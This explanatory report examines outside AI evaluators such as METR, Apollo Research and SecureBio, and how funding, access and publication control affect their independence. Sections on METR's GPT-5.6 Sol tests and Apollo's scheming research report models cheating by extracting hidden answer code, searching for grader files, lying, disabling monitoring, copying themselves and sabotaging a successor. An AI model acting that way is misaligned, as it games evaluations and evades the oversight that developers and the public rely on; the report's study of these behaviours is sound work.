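# Third-party AI evaluation organizations and the problem of independence

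## What do outside evaluators do, and what would make them independent?

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organizations that test companies' AI models and check safety claims about them. Most of their work concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In NPR's autumn 2026 news report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on outside verification, put the number of evaluators at a few dozen worldwide. The best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Transluce. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and several also take money from the developer. This dependence raises the question of how far the public can rely on their judgment.

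### What an evaluation is

In the simplest evaluations, an evaluator gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyzes the answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, has a set called World-Class Bio, made of open questions on biology so specialized that only a handful of people know the answers. In agentic tests, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, such as rebuilding a published biology program from the scientific paper that describes it. If tests show that a model is very good at hacking or virology, its developer may add safeguards so that the public version refuses dangerous requests.

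Evaluators have to interpret scores, because a model may fail a task if it lacks the ability, if the tester set the task up badly, or if it was trained to refuse. They therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. They also worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because this can change its behavior. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about settings other than the one tested. Mallen still thought the tests had produced valuable and fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing it to pursue a long-term goal.

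### Why bring in outsiders

Developers evaluate their own systems and know them better than outsiders do, but they also have a product to sell. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves. Developers accept a milder version of this criticism. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation. Governments also want outside evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced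 AI.

The fullest account of when developers find outsiders useful is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body to which several frontier developers belong. It describes three uses:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun its tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or read the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion.
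- Robustness means attacking the same question with different methods, which the assessor chooses.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise it lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

The Forum's member companies see most value in this when a model is near or past a capability threshold that would trigger extra safeguards, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is highly specialized or classified. A developer's tests are most worth repeating when they show that its model falls narrowly short of a dangerous threshold. For a model far below the thresholds, a limited check may be enough.

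OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, is an example of confirmation. Before the release, the company retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to critique the method instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

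This account of what outsiders are good for is sensible, but it reflects the view of the developers who hire them. It lets the developer decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. The Frontier Model Forum even allows a developer's own employees to carry out an open-ended assessment, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. It lists independent judgment as one feature of a good assessment, and leaves funding models and rules for sharing findings to future work.

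### One engagement, from invitation to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR and SecureBio both tested it before it went to a limited set of trusted organizations on June 26, 2026, and both published accounts of their testing.

An engagement begins when the developer invites an evaluator or agrees to its request, and the two then sign a contract. OpenAI has outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, the company's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work product from testing them. Under such terms, an evaluator must keep its results confidential unless it gets written permission to disclose them.

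METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of the model (a checkpoint is a version saved during training) and to a "railfree" version, which has neither the external filters nor the trained habit of refusing. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. The version an evaluator tests can determine the result. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which the model had to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of DNA suppliers. The version meant for release refused outright. The railfree version found a known, though impractical, method that got past one commercial screening tool on the large majority of attempts. An evaluator with only the release version would have learned that the safeguard worked, but not whether the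 model could do the task without it.

METR's main test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

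One decision about scoring changed the headline number more than twentyfold. Who does the evaluation matters in practice because the single figure readers see depends on many judgments, and a developer with a launch date has a preference about what that figure is. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and development, drawing on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

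The evaluator then drafts its report, and the company reads the draft. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, and that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften any wording. METR dated its summary June 26, the day of the limited release, so the public could not have considered the findings before OpenAI released the model.

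The developer still decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety process and do not replace it. Testing can also continue after launch. After the limited release, SecureBio measured the model's safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

### Five different jobs

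The GPT-5.6 Sol work was mostly capability testing, which measures what a model can do. Behavioral testing examines what a model tends to do without being told to, such as lying or cheating. The hardest behavior to test for is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Apollo Research became known for looking for it. Neither kind of test can replace the other, because a model can be capable of sabotage and never attempt it, or attempt it without the skill to succeed.

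A third job is to review developers' risk reports without testing the models directly. In these reports, some developers argue from evidence to a conclusion about how much danger their models pose. METR has done such reviews for Anthropic several times. A reviewer looks for bad inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, the method's weakness is that a reviewer can read how a safeguard should work but cannot see how it performs under stress.

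Evaluators have also begun to investigate incidents. In August 2026 METR published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A month earlier, METR had set out the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. Because the evaluator is reconstructing an event, logs and internal records matter more than a fresh copy of the model.

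The fifth job is auditing, which means checking whether a company keeps its own commitments. Evaluators mostly do not do this, though people often assume they do. METR's staff wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that the organization had never intended to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief to press for real audits, has proposed a scale of assurance levels. According to Fortune (2026), the outside testing that developers now use resembles the scale's lowest level.

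The main organizations differ in what they test and how they fund their work. The entries for METR and SecureBio follow terms that METR published on its *Featured Research* page and that SecureBio has made public.

| Organization | Legal form | Specialty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous AI agents; automation of AI research; reviews of risk reports | No payment from developers for risk assessments; accepts free model access and usage credits |
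| Apollo Research | Founded as a nonprofit | Scheming and deception | Developers among others |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological misuse | Developers cover the costs of some engagements; SecureBio takes no funding for others |
| Irregular | Private company | Cybersecurity | Developers among others |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Research on how models behave | Mainly donors |
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government bodies | Security-relevant capabilities and safeguards | Taxpayers |

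### Independence as five questions

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. No single fact about an organization shows whether it meets this demanding definition, but five separate questions are easier to check.

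1. Who chooses the evaluator? At present the developer does. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the developer controls the terms whether it merely agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one.
2. Who pays? OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline.
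3. Who controls access? This covers time as well as data. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model, and SecureBio got four, NPR reported. AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, puts the time often necessary at 20 or more.
4. Who controls publication? A developer may hold a right to approve the whole text, or only a right to point out trade secrets. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information and gives them no authority to remove unfavorable findings.
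5. What ties do the staff have? METR has disclosed that it works out of a research center that also hosts some AI company employees, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point in their careers.

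An evaluator can pass one of these and fail another in the same report. METR took no payment for assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did receive free model use, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator can also lose good terms from one engagement to the next. In May 2026, the companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the publication, but in June the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation again required approval.

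Proposed minimum standards tend to focus on the middle of the list. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study of evaluators who work inside a developer, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and rewards that depend on the outcome. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still be chosen by the developer.

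### No right of entry

No general law entitles an outside evaluator to examine a frontier model before release. Such access depends, as Kalkar and colleagues put it, on the goodwill of a small group of companies. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it. A law California passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation, but developers need not hire them. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but it will not give any particular critic the right to conduct one.

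A developer that dislikes an evaluator's last report can therefore leave it off the next list without breaking a contract or having to explain why. Invitations have lapsed before. The 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* observed that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The gap may have had nothing to do with what METR wrote, and METR's later list of work shows that the invitations resumed. But an evaluator in this position cannot easily tell whether it was left out deliberately or because of scheduling, and may become more cautious in either case. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

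Developers say they invite outsiders to build trust, and approval from an evaluator that nobody believes does little to build it. This gives developers some reason to choose credible evaluators, but it is hard to say in the abstract how strong that reason is compared with their power to withhold an invitation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." METR marks 19 of the 22 risk assessments and model evaluations on its page as partnerships with a company, which gives a rough sense of the scale of the dependence. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose developers had already put them on the internet for anyone to download.

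## How is METR funded, and what does it still depend on?

METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, so it is a good case for studying how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing fees and what it still needs from the companies.

### From OpenAI to a separate nonprofit

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years there. She told TIME that she thought a neutral outside organization should develop AI evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more effective pressing for safety practices from outside.

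Barnes started the group that year as ARC Evals, part of an AI safety nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The group first studied whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 to test, but withheld the final version and did not let the team train the model further on the team's own tasks. Barnes later told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that her team had forecast how quickly the public would find abilities in GPT-4 that the team's tests had missed. The public found fewer than the team had thought likely.

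ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and that December it became a standalone nonprofit called METR, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts. By early 2024 it had 20 employees.

By then, some people had mistaken METR for an auditor. METR corrected them, describing its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. An organization hoping to sell audits would have had a reason not to correct the mistake.

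### Where the money comes from

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large grant came from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organization TED. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organization RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

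METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, CNBC (2026) reported from its tax filing. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is a big increase, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's share of the Audacious grant was larger than all the contributions it recorded in 2024, so at least part of that grant must be counted in other years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get an "annualized" $142 million, which is a poor guide to what METR can spend in a year.

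METR names several kinds of donor:

- Foundations include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.
- Individual donors include people from the trading firm Jane Street and Dylan Field, who co-founded the design software company Figma.
- Some money comes through pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose managers distribute many people's gifts.
- The UK AI Security Institute also supports METR.

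A small part of METR's income is a fee from the European AI Office for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The office is a paying customer, but it enforces the EU's rules for the largest models and has no model of its own to sell.

METR explains this arrangement in *Why donate?*, arguing that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. It also says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising. A developer that commissions a test will usually want to know about its own next model. But METR's best-known result, that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, is about the whole industry, and it is hard to see which company would have commissioned it.

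### What METR refuses

METR says it refuses payment for both model evaluations and reviews of developers' safety claims. It also says it has not accepted any funding from AI companies. This second statement describes METR's record and is not a promise about every kind of work it might do in future.

METR cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." The phrase "at the direction of" also rules out gifts that an employee asks a foundation or a donor-advised fund to make.

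METR was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, according to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post by Barnes that seems to date from 2025. She said that senior decision-makers could not give and that such gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding. She offered this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." Those limits would have allowed METR to draw 40% of its budget from the staff of companies it assessed, which would have made it hard to persuade anyone of its independence, so the later ban is a real improvement.

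METR's conflict of interest policy for its assessments of companies commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose in each report any that remain. According to Protos, the policy adds that METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders." METR cannot remove some conflicts, such as the close personal relationships between its staff and company staff that it disclosed on one project, and readers have to judge for themselves how much these matter.

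Shares are easier to give up than friendships, but Barnes's case shows that it can still take time. She has written that she would have sold the equity OpenAI gave her sooner, but that the company offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021, while she still worked there, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

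METR's donor rule, as worded, covers employees but does not mention investors, or foundations that own shares in an AI company. It may also miss an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to support METR, because the employee has not directed the gift. Outsiders would struggle to check for such funding. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding and relationships with developers among the subjects it sorts into six levels of secrecy.

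Indirect stakes became a public controversy in September 2026, when the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic's rising value was helping to pay for METR. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Forbes had reported that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. Bass claimed that this wealth reaches METR through the foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

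Protos relayed the allegation without checking it and did not trace any Anthropic shares to METR's current budget. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others." In 2022, however, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, which housed METR's team at the time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

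None of this shows that a donor influenced an evaluation, but Bass did find a gap. A rule about employees would not stop a foundation that owned Anthropic shares from funding METR, even though the foundation would have more to give away if Anthropic prospered.

### What developers still supply

Companies charge for their models by the token, a short fragment of text. METR gets what it calls significant free tokens from developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote in a fundraising post that several companies kept providing free access for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

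METR accepts this help from the same companies whose cash it refuses, and the help is worth a lot of money. Barnes told Filan that the most realistic kind of test might be a task lasting several weeks, which could use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A useful evaluation needs many tasks and repeated attempts at each, although shorter tasks cost much less.

Free tokens give developers less leverage over METR than they appear to. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could buy tokens for released models like any other customer, and donors could cover the cost. But METR cannot buy access to unreleased models, raw chains of thought or interviews with the engineers, which only the developer can provide.

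METR's own acknowledgments show how much it depends on AI companies' goodwill. In its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a process that allowed more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. By thanking them for editorial independence, METR also acknowledged that they could have withheld it. It gave special thanks to the employees who had put substantial effort into a process with no template.

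METR also depends, to a lesser extent, on individual employees of AI developers. To learn whether a task is a fair test of AI research skill, METR needs skilled people to try it, and the hardest tasks require top machine-learning engineers. Barnes recalled asking a research engineer from Anthropic to attempt one. The engineer spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that failed and scored nothing, but METR learned something about the task from the attempt. If developers discouraged their staff from helping, METR would find it harder to build and run its tests.

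An evaluator learns less from a lab's employees if they are worried about talking to it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

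### Competing for the same people

METR recruits from the companies it assesses. Barnes came from OpenAI and had also worked at DeepMind. *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, a profile by the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that METR employs several former engineers and researchers from the main developers. Joe Benton had just joined from Anthropic, and Josh Engels had come from Google DeepMind.

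Barnes has defended this hiring as necessary. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards, and METR needs staff who can follow those details. Former insiders know which records exist and can recognize explanations that sound wrong. But they may also be biased by friendships at the company or anger towards it, which METR's habit of disclosing ties helps address.

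People can also move from an evaluator to a developer. METR's website lists its current staff, but does not show how many former employees now work for the companies it assesses. A researcher who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, even if METR itself has none, and this could affect the researcher's judgment even though METR refuses fees.

METR's high pay slightly reduces the incentive for staff to leave for AI companies. Its *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with top AI labs, and job postings in the summer of 2026 offered up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. But as a nonprofit, METR can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than a salary. Because METR competes with these companies on salary, they in effect set the wages that its donors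 must fund.

### Does refusing fees secure independence?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor that publishes an unfavorable report has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it. METR avoids the direct form of this problem by refusing fees. If OpenAI stopped working with it, METR could still pay its staff. It could also keep measuring released models and running studies like its trial of how AI tools affect experienced programmers, which needed no developer's permission.

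Donor funding makes METR only partly independent of AI companies, because its access to them helps it raise money. METR's donation page gives three examples of work that donors have made possible. One is the Frontier Risk Report, which METR could not have produced without the four companies that took part. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, said in RAND's *Canary* that the project funded by a grant RAND shares with METR was exciting because it would assess frontier systems while they were still in development. Only a developer can allow that. Since some donors are paying for an evaluator with this kind of access, a company that shut METR out would not cut its funding directly but could make its next round of fundraising harder.

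Donors also create pressures. Xataka notes that several of METR's funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put growing weight on the dangers of advanced AI. Such donors might be disappointed to hear that the dangers were small. Bass complained of the opposite pressure, that METR has reason to go easy on Anthropic. Having many donors partly addresses both concerns, since METR could keep operating without any one of them, but it helps less if most of the donors share the same outlook.

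Another objection is that donated work can never grow large enough. Venkatasubramanian argued that evaluators need "a viable business model," and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania called the present ecosystem "not robust enough." For METR itself, money has not recently been the obstacle. Barnes's earlier fundraising post said that a shortage of funds was limiting recruitment to some degree, but by August 2026 she was telling Business Insider that METR could raise what it needed and was short of people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that she would ideally like a team many times larger. Donors have also been at least as generous to METR as investors have been to Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that announced a $40 million funding round in the same month that METR reported its $71 million.

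The objection looks stronger given METR's ambitions. METR had about 35 employees that summer. If they all earned the top advertised salary, which they surely do not, the payroll would be about $17.6 million a year, and the new commitments would cover it for four years. On the same assumption, a team five times as large would cost $88 million a year in salaries alone. METR would have to repeat its record fundraising about every ten months, and it would be only one of the many evaluators the industry might need.

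In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, the consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It justified paying directly by citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR and other nonprofits were discussing similar work with Anthropic that they would fund themselves. For now, an evaluator that wants to avoid developers' money has to find donors to cover costs that the developers could easily afford.

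## Can Apollo Research judge companies that pay it?

Apollo Research is a London organization that specializes in evaluating AI models for scheming. It asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate, while METR refuses such fees. Apollo's founders had doubts about commercial work when they started, which makes their later decision to charge a useful test of whether a paid evaluator can stay independent.

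### From donations to investors

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It had enough money to start but was about $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. The founders had not decided whether to stay a nonprofit or become a restricted kind of for-profit company that sold audits or software. They warned that trying to maximize profits from such services "introduces obvious perverse incentives," and wrote that ideally donors or governments would pay for all of Apollo's work.

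Apollo started with donor money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of about $1.5 million, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later one of about $2.2 million. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Kevin Bass attacked its links to Anthropic in 2026, so even Apollo's charitable funding came with a possible tie to a developer.

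After a year, Apollo Research (2024) reported seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts. The UK AI Security Institute had hired it to build tests for deception. Apollo had also tested OpenAI's service for customizing models before the service launched, and advised an unnamed AI company on the part of its safety policy about deceptive models. Apollo's managers spent much of their time raising money. It could not match industry salaries or make offers quickly, so it lost some people to industry jobs.

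Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) says that frontier AI companies were among Apollo's paying clients by the end of 2024. Apollo had enough money to run for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring donations of at least $1 million. The lack of such donors probably helps explain why it moved towards commercial work. METR's $71 million is evidence that donors can now support an evaluator on a large scale, but METR announced that money seven months after Apollo changed its legal form.

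In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round. The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It said donors would continue to support some of its research and policy work.

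Investors were paying for a new product team that builds software to monitor AI agents. Its product, Watcher, can block a coding agent's actions as they happen, or let a security team review what agents did earlier. Apollo Research said in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations had become the "second priority" of its scheming research, behind basic research on whether and how future models will scheme. Apollo describes the product arm as separate, but its *About Apollo* page lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both leadership and the product team.

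### What the legal form requires

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, which protects them legally if they turn down profitable work that would harm the public purpose. But the law does not cap profits, require an evaluator to publish its findings, or stop it from taking money from the companies it judges. Generally only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the public purpose, so a member of the public who thought Apollo had judged a client too leniently could not.

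Apollo therefore added its own safeguards. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors," who must be independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this. Mission directors fill a third of the seats on a board of either three or six, so the other directors can outvote them unless Apollo has given them a veto it did not mention.

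The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He seems unlikely to want Apollo to be lenient, but he was already one of its three official advisers by April 2024.

### The case for charging

Apollo published the main points of its conflict of interest policy in November 2025, in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants AI evaluation to become an industry like larger, established ones, and argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Until better arrangements exist, it generally asks the parties it works for to pay "fair market value." It also follows four rules:

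1. Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the result.
2. Apollo does not take grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. Anyone with a financial interest in an organization stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
4. Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The argument for fair pay has some force, because donors would struggle to support a whole industry of evaluators. A fee for defined work is also easier to examine than a favor. But "fair market value" is hard to establish when only a handful of companies train frontier models and, as the buyers, have a lot of influence over the price.

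The rules deal well with crude forms of influence. A developer cannot offer a bonus for a good result, or make a large donation while Apollo is testing its model. But the rule on grants and investments does not limit the size of contracts, and as published it does not cover an investor who also owns shares in a developer. Recusal can address the conflict of an employee who owns OpenAI stock, but not Apollo's need for OpenAI's next contract.

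According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, the nonprofit that campaigns for real audits, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's policy is similar. Apollo differs from both in treating payment from developers as something evaluators should ask for.

### Testing for scheming and training against it

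Apollo became known for tests it published in December 2024. It told six models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to pursue a goal such as more efficient public transport no matter what. During the task, each model read files showing that its developers wanted something different and had set up monitoring to stop it. Apollo tested whether the model would then disable the monitoring, copy itself to another server or lie.

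Five of the six models schemed in at least one task, according to Trust My Science's *IA : le nouveau modèle d'OpenAI (o1) a menti et manipulé*. When Apollo questioned the models afterwards, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 admitted to scheming about 80% of the time, and o1 less than 20%. But the models schemed "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal," according to Apollo's own summary. The results showed that models of that generation could scheme, but gave little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

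OpenAI let Apollo test o1 before its release. Apollo published a paper alongside OpenAI's system card, with more detail and additional results, and the press covered it widely. The publicity was unflattering for a new product, but OpenAI kept inviting Apollo back. Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists tests for nine later OpenAI system cards.

In 2025 the two organizations worked together on training to reduce covert actions, which include lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The rules banned covert actions and required the model to be open about its reasoning and intentions.

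The team then ran 26 kinds of test in more than 180 simulated settings, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini, about a thirtyfold drop in both.

Some of the improvement may have come from models realizing they were being tested. The training made them mention this more often in their written reasoning. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such thoughts and decreased when they added them. The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. The training suppressed the sabotage, but hostile prompts could bring it back. Later training aimed only at performance made deception more common again.

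In this study, unlike in a pre-release test, Apollo had helped develop the treatment, so it had an interest in the treatment working. OpenAI was already using deliberative alignment, and if it trains later models with what it learned from the study, Apollo may end up judging the results of its own work. The joint paper gave readers good reasons to doubt its most impressive numbers, which is some evidence that the partnership had not made Apollo uncritical. But OpenAI's researchers were co-authors, so OpenAI approved of those caveats too.

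### When models recognize the test

Evaluation awareness has since become a central problem for Apollo. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Some models looked for files with names like "grader.py" to learn how the test would score them.

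Apollo's summaries of its work for the 2026 system cards show how it handled this:

| Model | Developer | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Anthropic | Declined to give any formal assessment |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | OpenAI | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March) | OpenAI | Low rates of covert deception and sabotage, comparable to two earlier models |
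| GPT-5.5 (April) | OpenAI | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |
| Muse Spark (May) | Meta | Highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | OpenAI | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of Apollo refusing to draw a conclusion. Its summary gives no reason, but Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research* entry connects the refusal to the model's very high evaluation awareness. Declining was sensible if Apollo thought the tests would reveal little. A contractor keen to please could have reported that it saw nothing alarming, which many readers would have taken as approval. Anthropic still released the model without a conclusion from Apollo.

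The findings on OpenAI's models also became more cautious. In late 2025 Apollo concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 probably could not cause catastrophic harm by scheming. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, its main findings were only comparisons with other models. Such comparisons can be correct but offer little reassurance, because each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them being "substantially" worse than the models before it.

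In its 2023 announcement, Apollo promised that if its methods proved inadequate, it would make this widely known and argue against building potentially dangerous models. It has kept at least the first half of that promise. Apollo Research's *Our blog* summarizes Hobbhahn's Senate testimony of September 2026, in which he warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. The warning also suits Apollo's interests, since it sells monitoring software and wants deeper access to developers. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is a reason to check Apollo's evidence.

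### How payment could change an evaluator's judgment

A developer's influence begins when it chooses an evaluator. Suppose two equally honest evaluators disagree about how much evidence is needed to call a model deceptive. If developers tend to hire the one that requires more evidence, published evaluations will become more lenient overall, even though neither evaluator has changed its standard. Apollo's rules cannot prevent this because they apply only to evaluations Apollo is hired to do.

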